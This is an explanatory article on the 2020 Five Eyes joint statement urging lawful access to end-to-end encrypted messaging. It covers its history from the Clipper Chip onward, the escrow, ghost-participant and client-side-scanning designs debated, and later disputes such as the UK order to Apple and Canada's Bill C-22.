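# The 2020 Five Eyes statement on end-to-end encryption and joint government pressure on technology design

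## The dispute over government access to encrypted messages before 2020

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipients of a message hold the keys to it, so the company carrying the message cannot read it. On 11 October 2020 the Five Eyes, India and Japan published a joint statement asking technology companies to design such services so that police with legal authority could still read what passed through them. The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which share intelligence under an alliance dating from the 1940s. Their governments call this lawful access, meaning that police or intelligence agencies can read data when the law authorises it. Critics call it a backdoor, a way into an encrypted system built for someone other than its users. By 2020 the two sides had been arguing for nearly thirty years.

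### What a company can hand over

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right secret value, called a key, can read it. Suppose Alice writes to Bob through an ordinary messaging service. Her phone encrypts the message before sending it to the company's server, but the company holds the key. The server unscrambles the message, keeps a copy, and encrypts it again before sending it to Bob. Someone intercepting the message on the network cannot read it, but the company can, and it can give the text to police who have a warrant. It can also run software on every user's messages without a warrant or a suspect, for example to look for known images of child abuse.

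End-to-end encryption rests on an idea that the researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976. Bob's phone makes two linked keys. Anyone may have the public key, which can only scramble messages. The private key, which unscrambles them, stays on Bob's phone. Alice's phone fetches Bob's public key, scrambles her message and sends it through the company's server, which cannot read it. Real messaging apps add further layers, but the principle is the same. Given the same warrant, the company can hand over the scrambled text and whatever it has recorded about the two accounts, such as names, profile pictures and the times of messages. It cannot hand over what the messages say, so police have to get that from Alice's or Bob's phone.

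When a service adopts this design, governments therefore lose access to a suspect's messages under a warrant, and they also lose the benefit of the company's routine search of everybody's messages. The dispute in the 1990s was entirely about warrants, but by 2019 the loss of routine searches had become the governments' stronger argument.

### The Clipper Chip and the wiretap law of 1994

The Clinton administration made the first large attempt to spread strong encryption while preserving government access. On 16 April 1993 it announced the Clipper Chip, a microchip that government engineers had developed for telephones. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described the programme as voluntary and said it gave the police no new powers, since agents would still need legal authority for a wiretap.

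The chip relied on key escrow, a design in which a third party keeps a copy of the decryption key, or the means to rebuild it, so that the authorities can use it later. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes how it worked. Each chip had its own permanent key, which the government split into two parts held by separate agencies. Each call also had a temporary key. At the start of the call, the chip sent a short block of data containing its serial number and a copy of the temporary key, encrypted with the permanent key. Agents tapping the line recorded this block along with the call. They then used the serial number to get the two parts of the permanent key from the agencies, combined them, and decrypted the temporary key so they could listen to the call.

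Officials could use export rules and government purchases, as well as persuasion, to promote Clipper. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed an arms-export licence to sell it abroad, and licences would be easier to get for Clipper products. In 1992, AT&T had announced a telephone encryption device without escrow. The government persuaded the company to switch to Clipper and agreed to buy a significant quantity of the new model, at over $1,000 each. No other company built a full product around the system.

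The Clipper chip had little support outside government. *Doomed to Repeat History* reports that two of the 320 public comments the US standards agency received were favourable (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015). Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which the government held the keys. In 1994 Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could defeat the part of the chip that gave the government access and still use its strong encryption.

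Kehl and colleagues credit this discovery with ending Clipper. Blaze himself thinks escrow would have failed even with a sound chip, because a growing database of keys was an obvious target for thieves and because Clipper required expensive hardware just as software encryption was becoming almost free. Another scholarly account, *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, emphasizes industry's warning that escrow would hold back the American technology sector abroad. Later events fit these broader explanations better than the chip's flaw does. In 1995 and 1996 the administration proposed software versions of escrow, under which certified private agents would hold the keys and participating companies could export stronger products. Those plans also failed, although they didn't rely on the flawed chip. In 1997 the administration asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body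 of mostly rich countries, to endorse key escrow, but the organisation's final recommendation opposed it. In September 1999 the White House gave up nearly all its limits on exporting retail encryption products.

Congress had meanwhile settled a narrower question in the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA) of 1994, which requires telephone carriers to be able to isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to the government under a court order or other lawful authorisation. The Act does not let law enforcement require a specific design or forbid a feature. It also exempts "information services", broadly those that store or process information rather than carry calls. A carrier need not decrypt anything unless it provided the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt it. Carriers must therefore make wiretaps possible, but they may offer encryption that makes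 those wiretaps useless. Kehl and colleagues quote the legislative history to show that Congress understood this.

### Apple, the FBI and the British statute

For more than a decade, the police appeared to lose little from the settlement. Blaze cites the official count of American wiretaps for 2010, when investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 cases and it never kept them from getting the evidence. Ordinary phones did not yet come with encryption switched on. In September 2014, Apple announced that it would encrypt iPhones by default, and Google said much the same about Android a few days later. James Comey, then director of the FBI, objected that such features would "allow people to place themselves beyond the law" and called on Congress to require companies to keep a way in, but Congress passed no such law.

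In 2016 the FBI tried to force Apple to unlock the iPhone of Syed Farook, one of the attackers in the December 2015 San Bernardino shooting. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* credits the dispute with making encryption a topic of household conversation, perhaps for the first time. The FBI already had the phone and was not asking Apple to intercept messages in transit, but the dispute was still about design, because it raised the question of whether a government can oblige a company to defeat protections it has built into its own product.

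The UK Parliament gave ministers a power of that kind in the same year. Under section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a minister may issue a technical capability notice, an order requiring a company to maintain the ability to help with surveillance. A notice can require the company to remove "electronic protection" that it, or someone acting for it, has applied to communications or data. Ministers can also issue notices to companies outside the United Kingdom. The minister must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve it. Section 255 requires the minister to first consult the company and weigh technical feasibility, cost and the number of users. Once the notice is issued, the company must comply and may not disclose its existence without the minister's permission.

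CALEA does not require a carrier to change its encryption, and a carrier that holds no key does not have to decrypt anything. A British minister, by contrast, can order a company to make itself able to help. It is less clear from the text of the British law how far this power extends to end-to-end encryption. The company's app encrypts Alice's message, but it does so on her phone and with keys the company never sees. To "remove" that encryption, the company would have to change the service, and the minister would have to consider whether that was feasible. The UK government later used this power against Apple.

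### The joint statements of 2017 and 2018

The five governments also began to press companies together through the Five Country Ministerial, the regular meeting of their security and interior ministers. The first effort, a communiqué from Ottawa published in Public Safety Canada's *Five Country Ministerial 2017* (2017), was mild. In two sentences on encryption, ministers complained that it could "severely undermine public safety efforts" and promised to talk to companies and "explore shared solutions". Some had hoped for more. Civil society groups, in Human Rights Watch's *Joint Letter to Five Eyes Intelligence Agencies Regarding Encryption* (2017), quoted an aim of reaching a common position on the legal obligations of device makers and social media companies, but the communiqué did not include one.

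The ministers met again on Australia's Gold Coast in August 2018 and invited senior figures from the industry, who did not come. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial Statement on Countering the Illicit Use of Online Spaces* (2018) records the ministers' disappointment. A separate text from the same month, the department's *Statement of Principles on Access to Evidence and Encryption*, went well beyond the position taken in Ottawa. Interior ministers and attorneys general now encouraged companies to "voluntarily establish lawful access solutions" in their products. They said that governments should favour no particular technology and that each company could fit a solution to its own systems. They conceded that access would sometimes be impossible, though they thought such cases should be rare. In the final paragraph, they warned that if obstacles to access persisted,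 the governments might turn to "technological, enforcement, legislative or other measures".

Australia's Parliament passed the Assistance and Access Act within four months, on 6 December 2018, the last sitting day of the year, as the law firm HSF Kramer noted in *The Assistance and Access Act 2018* (2018). The Act took effect two days later and gave the authorities three instruments. According to the Australian Department of Home Affairs, a technical assistance request is voluntary and protects a company that helps from civil liability. A technical assistance notice is compulsory, but covers only help within what the company already does. A technical capability notice, issued by the Attorney-General, goes furthest into product design because it can require a company to build an ability it lacks.

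Parliament barred the authorities from using any of the three to ask or require a company to build a "systemic weakness" or "systemic vulnerability" into its products. A tool for opening one suspect's account may be usable on every account, and engineers and ministers could easily disagree over whether it is systemic. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 49, 2018–19*, written by parliamentary researchers while the bill was still under debate, listed the ambiguity of these terms among the key issues, along with whether the scheme needed authorisation or oversight by judges.

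### Facebook's plan and the open letter of 2019

On 6 March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, set out a plan to extend end-to-end encryption to all the company's messaging services. WhatsApp already had it, and Messenger offered it only to users who switched it on. The plan gave the ministers a specific product to discuss, and their demands became more specific when they met in London that July. The year before, they had encouraged voluntary solutions of any kind. Now their communiqué, *Joint meeting of Five Country Ministerial and quintet of Attorneys-General* (2019), said that companies should include "mechanisms in the design of their encrypted products and services" through which governments with legal authority could obtain readable data. The ministers also asked that companies remain able to act against illegal content themselves, a demand that concerns routine searching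 rather than warrants. They welcomed Zuckerberg's promise to consult governments and added that the consultation must "genuinely influence design decisions".

Three of the five governments then wrote to Zuckerberg. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Open Letter* (2019), dated 4 October, was signed by the British Home Secretary Priti Patel, the US Attorney General William Barr, the acting US Secretary of Homeland Security Kevin McAleenan and the Australian Home Affairs Minister Peter Dutton. No minister from Canada or New Zealand signed. The four officials asked Facebook not to go ahead without ensuring "no reduction to user safety" and a means of lawful access. They also asked Facebook "and other companies" to do four things: build public safety into their systems so that they could keep acting against illegal content, let police obtain content in "a readable and usable format", consult governments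 in a way that affected design decisions, and hold the change back until their safety systems were fully tested and working. The last condition was new, and it amounted to a request for a say over the launch date.

The letter's case rests mainly on child protection. In 2018 Facebook made 16.8 million reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American body that receives companies' reports of child sexual abuse material. These made up more than 90 per cent of all the reports NCMEC received. NCMEC estimated that it would lose 70 per cent of Facebook's reports, or about 12 million a year, because of encryption. That figure is a forecast, and a report does not necessarily correspond to one child or one criminal case. The ministers came closer to measuring results when they cited an estimate from the UK's National Crime Agency that Facebook's reports had led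 in one year to more than 2,500 arrests in the United Kingdom and the safeguarding of almost 3,000 children. They acknowledged that nobody had quantified the trade-off between privacy and detection. They gave no figure for the other half of their complaint, the messages that police could not read even with a warrant.

Before the letter was published, Facebook said it stood by its plan, as Abril (2019) reported in *Facebook ‘Strongly Opposes’ Reported Letter by AG Barr*. The heads of WhatsApp and Messenger gave the company's full answer on 9 December (Facebook, 2019). They refused to build a backdoor, which they called "a gift to criminals, hackers and repressive regimes", arguing that nobody could make one for a single purpose and keep others out. They promised to keep answering valid legal requests with "the information we have available". They added that, without reading messages, WhatsApp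 was banning two million accounts a month based on patterns of abuse and scanning unencrypted profile and group information for images of child exploitation. Ten months later, ministers from all five countries, joined by India and Japan, made the request to the industry again. The passages of their statement quoted in New America's *The “Five Eyes” Still Can’t See Straight on Encryption* (2020) repeat the letter to Zuckerberg almost word for word.

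## The statement of October 2020 and the arguments over it

### The text and its signatories

In October 2020, the *International Statement* (2020) repeated three of the four requests in the letter to Zuckerberg. Priti Patel, William Barr, Peter Dutton and their fellow signatories asked technology companies to build public safety into the design of their systems, to give police readable content under an authorisation that was lawful, necessary and proportionate, and to take part in consultation that "genuinely influences design decisions". They dropped the fourth request, for a delay until safety systems worked.

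The signatories complained that end-to-end encryption prevents companies from searching messages themselves and police from getting access to them under a warrant. They said that they supported strong encryption and rejected approaches that would "materially weaken or limit security systems". They objected only to "particular implementations" that rule out legal access altogether. But ordinary end-to-end encryption always rules out access through the company, so it is hard to see which end-to-end encrypted messaging services they did not object to.

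The signatories proposed no technical design, set no deadline and threatened no penalty. They left companies to find "reasonable, technically feasible solutions", and dropped the 2018 warning that governments might legislate if obstacles persisted. Their offer to work with industry was broad, though, and also covered device encryption, custom encrypted applications and "encryption across integrated platforms", although a locked phone held as evidence and a message in transit pose quite different engineering problems.

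*International Statement* (Marañon, 2020), a news item for the website Lawfare, reported that the signatories were urging companies to include "mechanisms in the design" of encrypted products. The phrase has caused some confusion because it comes from the London communiqué of July 2019, which the signatories quoted as a sign of growing consensus among governments. They also quoted the Council of the European Union, which in October 2019 had urged industry to ensure lawful access "without prohibiting or weakening encryption". Critics think nobody can meet that condition, which would make the consensus partly an agreement on incompatible aims.

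Patel, Barr and Dutton signed by name, as did Bill Blair of Canada and Andrew Little of New Zealand, whose governments had not joined the letter to Zuckerberg. India and Japan appear only as countries, with no minister or department. They mainly added weight to the statement, since the seven countries together accounted for a fifth of Facebook's users, according to the Home Office's *Home Secretary and international partners tell tech companies to put child safety first* (2020). Japan may also have had a diplomatic motive, as a Nikkei report, which Goodfellow (2020) circulated as *Five Eyes and Japan call for Facebook backdoor to monitor crime*, linked its decision to a wish for closer ties with the alliance. The Japanese civil society group JCA-NET asked the government to withdraw in *Against Crypto Regulations* (2021), arguing that the statement violated the secrecy of communication guaranteed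 by Article 21 of the constitution.

Public Safety Canada's *International Statement* also lists Singapore, Georgia, Jordan and Ecuador at the foot. The British government added them to the Home Office's *International statement* (2020) page on 16 January 2023 without explaining when or how they had joined, so they may have signed before that date.

### The evidence on child abuse

The signatories mentioned terrorism and violent crime, but all their figures on harm concerned children. The main one came from the WePROTECT Global Alliance, a coalition of governments, companies and charities, which reported that Facebook Messenger was the source of nearly 12 million of the 18.4 million reports of child sexual abuse material that NCMEC received worldwide in 2018. The signatories also cited NCMEC's October 2019 forecast that more than half of the reports to its CyberTipline, the system companies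 use to submit them, would disappear if end-to-end encryption were introduced without some way to protect children.

These two figures are not fully independent. Messenger's share was about 65 per cent, so anyone who assumes that encryption would end nearly all of Messenger's reports arrives at "more than half". That assumption was open to question, since Facebook said it had other ways to find abusers, and only later counts could test it. Still, the figures show how much detection depended on one company being able to search one service.

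They have no bearing on the complaint about warrants. The signatories did not report how many investigations had failed because police could not read a message, and official forecasts on that subject have a poor record. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) recalls that in 1992 an FBI unit expected no more than 40 per cent of wiretaps, and possibly none, to be intelligible within three years. This did not happen. That error does not make the 2020 complaint false, but it is a reason to want a count of the failed investigations.

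### Key escrow

The signatories left the engineering to the companies, so the only way to judge their request is to try to carry it out. Suppose a judge has authorised the police to read what Alice sends to Bob.

When Alice sends Bob a message, her phone commonly encrypts it with a fresh key, then encrypts that key with Bob's public key so that his phone can recover it. Under key escrow, her phone also encrypts a second copy of the message key with an escrow agent's public key and sends both copies with the message. Police who intercept the message take it to the agent, who decrypts the second copy and gives them the message key without Bob noticing.

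The agent's private key is the problem because it opens everybody's messages. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) argued that this problem follows from what governments want and that no design can remove it. Any such system needs a very sensitive secret that someone must guard for years yet produce at short notice. American rules at the time called for keys within two hours, at any time of day, without the user's knowledge. Such a valuable secret would usually be kept offline or divided among several holders, but the 2015 paper explains that the demand for speed makes both impractical.

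That paper, by fifteen specialists including Diffie and Blaze, also showed that escrow had become harder to reconcile with good practice. Companies were adopting forward secrecy, in which two phones agree on new keys for each exchange and then destroy them, so that a thief who breaks in today cannot read last month's messages. An escrow key removes this protection, because anyone who steals it can read every recorded message that depended on it. Many systems also use the same key to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. Someone who obtains that key can forge messages as well as read them, which makes intercepted messages less reliable as evidence.

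Another question is who would hold the key. If Alice is in London and Bob is in Delhi, it might be a British agency, an Indian one, both, or the company. Abelson and colleagues raised this question about the United States and China in 2015, and the signatories of the 2020 statement did not address it.

Attackers have already exploited access built for governments. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the lawful-access feature of a Vodafone telephone switch to listen to about a hundred senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. When the US National Security Agency examined switches built to comply with American wiretap rules, it found security problems in every one submitted. The Internet Society's *Global Statement on the Role of Encryption in Securing Trust* (2025) concludes from the Salt Typhoon attacks of late 2024, a hacking campaign against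 telephone companies, that backdoors "always" compromise protection. A handful of cases cannot prove that, and these involved telephone wiretaps rather than escrowed keys, but they do show that capable attackers look for the access that governments require.

The two sides nearly agree that this option is a bad one. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two technical directors at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, called a global escrow system under government control "catastrophically dumb". A company that chose this option could not also keep the statement's promise not to weaken security.

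### The ghost participant

In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, Levy and Robinson (2018) suggested that a messaging company could secretly add the police to a conversation. To encrypt a message to Bob, Alice's phone needs his public key, which it usually requests from the company's directory of users and their devices. The company could send back two keys, Bob's and one belonging to the police, and Alice's phone would encrypt the message for both. The company would also have to suppress the notice that the app normally shows when somebody joins a conversation. Critics called the invisible recipient a ghost.

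The two officials compared this to the crocodile clips that police once attached to telephone lines. They wrote that everything would stay end-to-end encrypted, with "an extra 'end'" on one conversation. They wanted a person at the company to take part in every authorised request, which would limit the scale, and noted that in Britain both a minister and a judge must approve the use of the most intrusive powers. They offered the idea as a start to discussion, but their essay had official standing. Chloe Squires, the Home Office's director of national security, told legislators in her *Written testimony* that the British government was using the essay's six principles in its dealings with industry.

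The ghost proposal protects against theft better than escrow does, because no stored key can open old messages. Once the company adds the police to Alice and Bob's conversation, they receive only the messages sent from then on. An intruder would have to take over the directory and add himself to each conversation separately.

Under the plan, Alice can be less sure whom she is writing to. Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who leaked the NSA's secrets, objected that "No company-mediated identity could be trusted" (bit-tech, 2018). A coalition of civil society groups, security researchers and technology companies opposed the plan in an *Open Letter* (2019) to GCHQ, and Privacy International's *Ghosts in Your Machine* (2019) described it as a serious threat to both cybersecurity and human rights.

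The disagreement is about what counts as weakening a secure system. Levy and Robinson were right that their plan does not require changing the encryption. But Alice relies on her app to ensure that only the recipients can read her message and to show her who they are, and the ghost removes the second assurance. One of Levy and Robinson's own principles was that access should not "fundamentally change the trust relationship" between a company and its users. They would answer that companies can already betray their users, for instance with a malicious update, and that users already trust them not to. That is true of today's apps, but the plan would turn a possible betrayal into a standing procedure, with staff to run it and software to hide it, and any government with power over the company could then demand its use. Whether the ghost keeps the statement's promise therefore depends on whether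 "security systems" include the means of knowing who is in a conversation, and most users would probably say they do.

The plan would also cover only part of what the ministers asked for in 2020. Levy and Robinson considered access to a seized phone a very different problem, perhaps harder to solve proportionately, and thought there was too little research to be sure. Two years later the ministers added device encryption to their request and cited no new research. The ghost would also join only a suspect's conversations and could not search everyone else's, so it would not preserve Messenger's 12 million reports.

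### Client-side scanning

To keep those reports coming, a company would have to check photographs before encryption. Under client-side scanning, a program on Alice's phone reduces each picture to a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that barely changes when someone resizes or re-encodes the image. The program compares the fingerprint with a list drawn up by a body such as NCMEC. If it finds a match, the phone alerts the company, which may check the picture again, show it to a human reviewer and report Alice to the police. Otherwise, the picture goes to Bob with end-to-end encryption as usual. Software trained on examples can replace the list and recognise new images as well as known ones.

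The ministers never mentioned scanning, but *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) cited their statement as part of a push for it. That reading is reasonable, since a company can hardly act against the content of messages that no machine has examined.

Abelson and colleagues, most of them veterans of the earlier papers, consider scanning on the phone worse than a backdoor. A scanner searches everything on the phone without a warrant or a suspect, including notes and pictures the owner never meant to share, whereas a wiretap reaches only what people send. Only policy confines the scanner to images of abuse. A government could order the company to add other pictures to the list, and outsiders would struggle to notice, because they cannot legally possess the original images and so cannot check what the fingerprints represent. One precedent is Green Dam, a filter that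 China required on all new personal computers from 2009. The authorities promoted it as protection against pornography, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them. A flaw in the program let any website its users visited take over their computers.

People other than governments could also abuse the scanning program, because it runs on the phone, where anyone can reverse-engineer it. Outsiders took about two weeks to do this with NeuralHash, the fingerprinting method in Apple's 2021 scanning plan. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous programmers had made harmless pictures whose fingerprints matched those of quite different images. Someone could send such pictures to bring an innocent person under suspicion, or send thousands to overwhelm the reviewers. Researchers led by Shubham Jain also found that they could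 make a scanner miss 99.9 per cent of the images in their study by altering them almost invisibly. Even without abuse, an error rate of one in a thousand across billions of messages a day would leave millions for people to check.

These objections are not equally strong. People who try can easily evade scanning, but Messenger produced nearly 12 million reports while Facebook was searching it, so many senders evidently did not try. False matches and pressure to widen the list also affect scanning on a company's own servers, as the paper partly acknowledges. Moving the scanner to the phone creates two new problems, because it can then reach files that would never have left the device and attackers gain a copy to study. The forecast that governments would widen the search is a judgement about politics, but it has some basis, since by 2020 the European Union was already discussing terrorism and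 organised crime as further targets.

Scanning does not change the mathematics of encryption, but it makes the phone itself less trustworthy, so a minister and an engineer could disagree in good faith about whether it keeps the statement's promise. It also does not give the police Alice's ordinary messages, because the phone reports only matches. To grant both of the ministers' main requests, a company would need a scanner on everybody's phone and either escrow or a ghost for suspects.

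### The governments' case and the replies

Levy and Robinson made the best argument for access, which does not depend on any of these designs. They argued that security is a matter of degree. Every real system makes compromises, for instance for people who forget their passwords, and users already rely on companies to write sound code and guard their update keys. On this view, the useful question is how much risk a given form of access would add. They also conceded that governments could not expect "100 percent access 100 percent of the time".

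They also examined the alternative that critics often prefer, in which police hack the suspect's phone. To do that, an agency must keep a stock of software flaws that it hasn't reported to the manufacturers, which leaves every other user of the same phone exposed. Reliance on hacking would also feed a market in which criminals can buy. This is a serious point because it means that refusing to help also creates security risks. Their essay impressed even an opponent of exceptional access writing for Lawfare, who found it "something different" from the arguments one might expect.

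Critics replied that the degree of risk cannot be measured without a specific design. Abelson and colleagues had asked in 2015 that anyone proposing regulation first publish concrete technical requirements for outsiders to test, and had advised legislators to reject any proposal that came without them. By that standard, the ministers had not yet made a proposal in 2020. They were vague because the 2018 policy was to favour no particular technology, but this left engineers unable to test their central claim that companies could protect safety, privacy and security together. Most experts disagreed with the ministers' position, and Schneier (2019), in *Evaluating the GCHQ Exceptional Access Proposal*, had already put "pretty much all technologists" in the field on the other side.

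The question of which governments should have access was just as unsettled. Levy and Robinson wanted states to agree on a minimum standard of privacy protection and oversight. They suggested a possible model in the US Cloud Act, which lets approved foreign governments request data directly from American companies. The 2020 signatories referred to "strong safeguards and oversight" without defining either. The group later grew to eleven governments with very different courts and surveillance laws.

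Three advocacy groups issued the first organised reply within three days, in Global Partners Digital's *CDT, GPD and Internet Society respond to new statement from Five Eyes* (2020). They called the governments' position "incompatible with the technical reality of encryption". They agreed that public safety need not come at the expense of privacy, but denied that undermining encryption would achieve this. They also quoted the ministers' own remark that encryption protects journalists and human rights defenders in repressive states. New America argued that because the five countries share intelligence, a law in one can serve them all, and that Australia's Assistance and Access Act might give its partners material they could not lawfully have compelled at home.

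In November nine groups, most of them British, asked the British government to give up both backdoors and ghost users. ARTICLE 19's *Joint Civil Society Statement on Encryption* (2020) cited a survey in which 52 per cent of the British public were uncomfortable with companies looking through private messages for illegal or harmful content, and 29 per cent were comfortable. The groups' most specific demand was that the Online Harms Bill, then in preparation, explicitly exempt encrypted and private communications. Ministers could use the bill to turn a voluntary request into a legal duty.

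## What governments and companies did after the statement

### Company designs and the NCMEC forecast

Apple came closest to doing what the ministers wanted. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would check photographs for known images of child abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected. Apple postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022. That month it also introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that puts most iCloud data under end-to-end encryption.

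In December 2023 Meta, formerly Facebook, began encrypting personal chats on Messenger end to end by default. Three of the governments had asked it to halt this change in 2019, and Meta made it without the lawful access their ministers had requested. The work took more than four years, and Meta had said in 2021 that it was going slowly to get it right.

Messenger's change allows a rough test of NCMEC's 2019 forecast that more than half of its CyberTipline reports would disappear. NCMEC says it received 36.2 million reports from companies and the public in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, the first full year after the change. This 43 per cent fall is fairly close to the forecast, but NCMEC had also begun letting companies combine reports about a single viral incident into one. When NCMEC counted the incidents separately, its 2024 figure was 29.2 million, about a fifth below the 2023 total.

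The forecast therefore looks too high, though neither figure covers Messenger alone. Meta introduced the encryption gradually, and other companies' reporting changed for their own reasons. Comparing 2024 with the 18.4 million reports of 2018 would be even more misleading, because it would show no loss. Reports had nearly doubled in between, and nobody knows how many Messenger would have produced in 2024 if Meta could still have searched it.

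### The British order to Apple

The British government had a legal power to compel companies, and it used that power on Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting. Under iCloud's standard protection, Apple holds the encryption keys and can give police readable data when they have a warrant. When a user turns on Advanced Data Protection, only that user's devices hold the keys.

In January 2025 the Home Office served Apple with a technical capability notice, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. The notice required Apple to be able to supply the data of users anywhere in the world under a warrant, even if they had turned on Advanced Data Protection, its optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud. Court documents obtained by the magazine describe a duty to remove electronic protection where "reasonably practicable". The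 law barred Apple from disclosing the notice, but the Washington Post reported it on 7 February.

Apple responded later that month by withdrawing the feature in the United Kingdom. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, wrote that British users lost it "entirely", but Apple's support page describes a narrower change. New users in the United Kingdom cannot turn the setting on, but Apple cannot turn it off remotely for those who already have it. Those users will have to turn it off themselves, within a period Apple has not specified, to keep their iCloud accounts. The page still had this wording in September 2026, when Tsai (2026), in *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK*, wondered whether Apple would ever enforce the requirement.

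The change affects ten kinds of data, including photographs, notes, files and whole-device backups. Another fifteen, such as health records and stored passwords, remain end-to-end encrypted by default, as do iMessage and FaceTime. British police can therefore get more from Apple about people who would otherwise have turned the setting on, but nothing new about those who already had. In 2020 the ministers had asked for services that were both strongly encrypted and accessible with a warrant. Apple instead gave its British customers a less protected service, including those not suspected of a crime.

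The most effective opposition came from the United States, which had signed the 2020 statement. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review and expressed "grave concern", and President Trump compared the demand to "something that you hear about with China". In July 2025 a British official told the Financial Times that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". On 19 August Gabbard announced that the United Kingdom had agreed to drop its demand for access to American citizens' protected data.

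The Financial Times reported on 1 October, however, that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, which Computer Weekly described as covering only British users. Two senior British figures told the Financial Times that Washington was no longer pressing them to withdraw it. The US had objected to a foreign government reading Americans' data, and on this account the narrower order largely met that objection. Apple still could not offer the feature to British users.

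Apple was meanwhile fighting the Home Office in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about the use of surveillance powers. It brought its first claim in early 2025. The Home Secretary wanted to keep even the existence of the claim secret and the hearing off the public list (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026). The judges refused in April 2025 and named the parties, and Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals then brought their own claim. In October the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of "a change in circumstances", which fits the reports of a replacement order. Bernard Keenan, a specialist in the 2016 Act at University College London, suggested then that Apple might have decided it could not beat an order confined to British users. Apple nevertheless brought a second claim in July 2026.

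The Home Secretary still would not confirm or deny that any notice existed. She argued that doing so would damage national security, and relied on evidence that ministers and officials had never departed from that position. This argument went badly, according to the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026). Newspapers had cited government sources for the notice, and the Home Office said it had looked into the leaks and identified nobody, but gave no details. It also produced no assessment showing that the disclosures of April 2025 had done harm.

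On 19 November 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice ([2026] UKIPTrib 9). The judges held that anyone with even a passing interest in the subject already knew this. They inferred that the government had itself authorised press briefings and had allowed Apple to brief members of the US administration, according to *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026), a summary from a barristers' chambers with members on both sides of the case.

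The tribunal did not decide whether the notice is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027. After the judgment, a government spokesperson told Martin that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". Apple says that it has never built a backdoor and never will. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Apple could read these backups and photographs until its customers turned on the new setting. The government can therefore say it is preserving an old ability, although Apple would have to redesign the setting to comply. The judges may have to decide whether the minister's power to order the removal of protection covers protection designed so that the company cannot remove it.

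### Canada's Bill C-22

Canada had no comparable power when it signed the 2020 statement. Its government first tried to obtain one through a border security bill in June 2025, met opposition from other parties, and introduced a separate measure, Bill C-22, in March 2026. Global News' *Liberals dismiss ‘tinfoil hat’ privacy fears as lawful access bill passes* reported that the House of Commons passed it on 18 June after the government cut the debate short.

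Part 2 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-22* (2026) would let the cabinet designate classes of "core providers" and require them to build and maintain the means of extracting information and handing it over. Police and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) would still need authority under existing law to obtain a message. The government expects core providers to include telephone and satellite companies, according to the Government of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2026). The public safety minister could also impose the same duties on any other electronic service provider through an order lasting up to two years, if the Intelligence Commissioner, an independent overseer, approved it. The bill defines an electronic service broadly enough to include nearly any app that stores or sends information for people in Canada.

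Core providers might also have to keep metadata (records of who contacted whom, when and from where) for up to six months. They could not be required to keep the content of messages or a customer's browsing history.

Two clauses of the bill protect encryption. One exempts a company from decrypting what a customer has encrypted unless the company supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. Signal, a non-profit messaging service, supplies the encryption for its users' messages but has no key, so it would not have to decrypt them. The other clause lets a company refuse any requirement that would introduce a "systemic vulnerability", which the bill defines as a weakness that creates a credible risk that someone without authority could reach secure information. The definition excludes risks that relate only to people who are under a warrant or similar order.

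Critics worry about that exclusion. Suppose the minister ordered Signal to build a way to copy a suspect's messages on the phone before the app encrypts them. Signal would not be decrypting anything, so the first clause might not protect it. Officials could say that the risk fell only on the suspect, while engineers would reply that the same code has to exist in every user's app. The same dispute has been possible under Australia's law since 2018. A Canadian court might well agree with the engineers, but Signal would have to go through a secret process to find out.

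The Canadian government denies that the bill permits backdoors. In Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2026), prepared for the minister, Gary Anandasangaree, officials argued that a company that could not meet a requirement without creating a systemic vulnerability "would not have to abide by" it. They added that the government would set requirements but not choose the technical solution, much as the Five Eyes ministers had promised in 2018.

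The practical case for extending Canada's rules on technical capability has little to do with encrypted messages. The existing rules date from 1995 and cover only voice calls. While investigating a terrorist group's movements, CSIS obtained a warrant to track one person's phone, but the provider had no way to track it, so CSIS had to use in-person surveillance. When a missing sixteen-year-old made an emergency call, her provider could identify the tower but not the phone's last location. These cases are good reasons to require better location tracking from telephone companies, but much weaker reasons for a power that extends to messaging apps.

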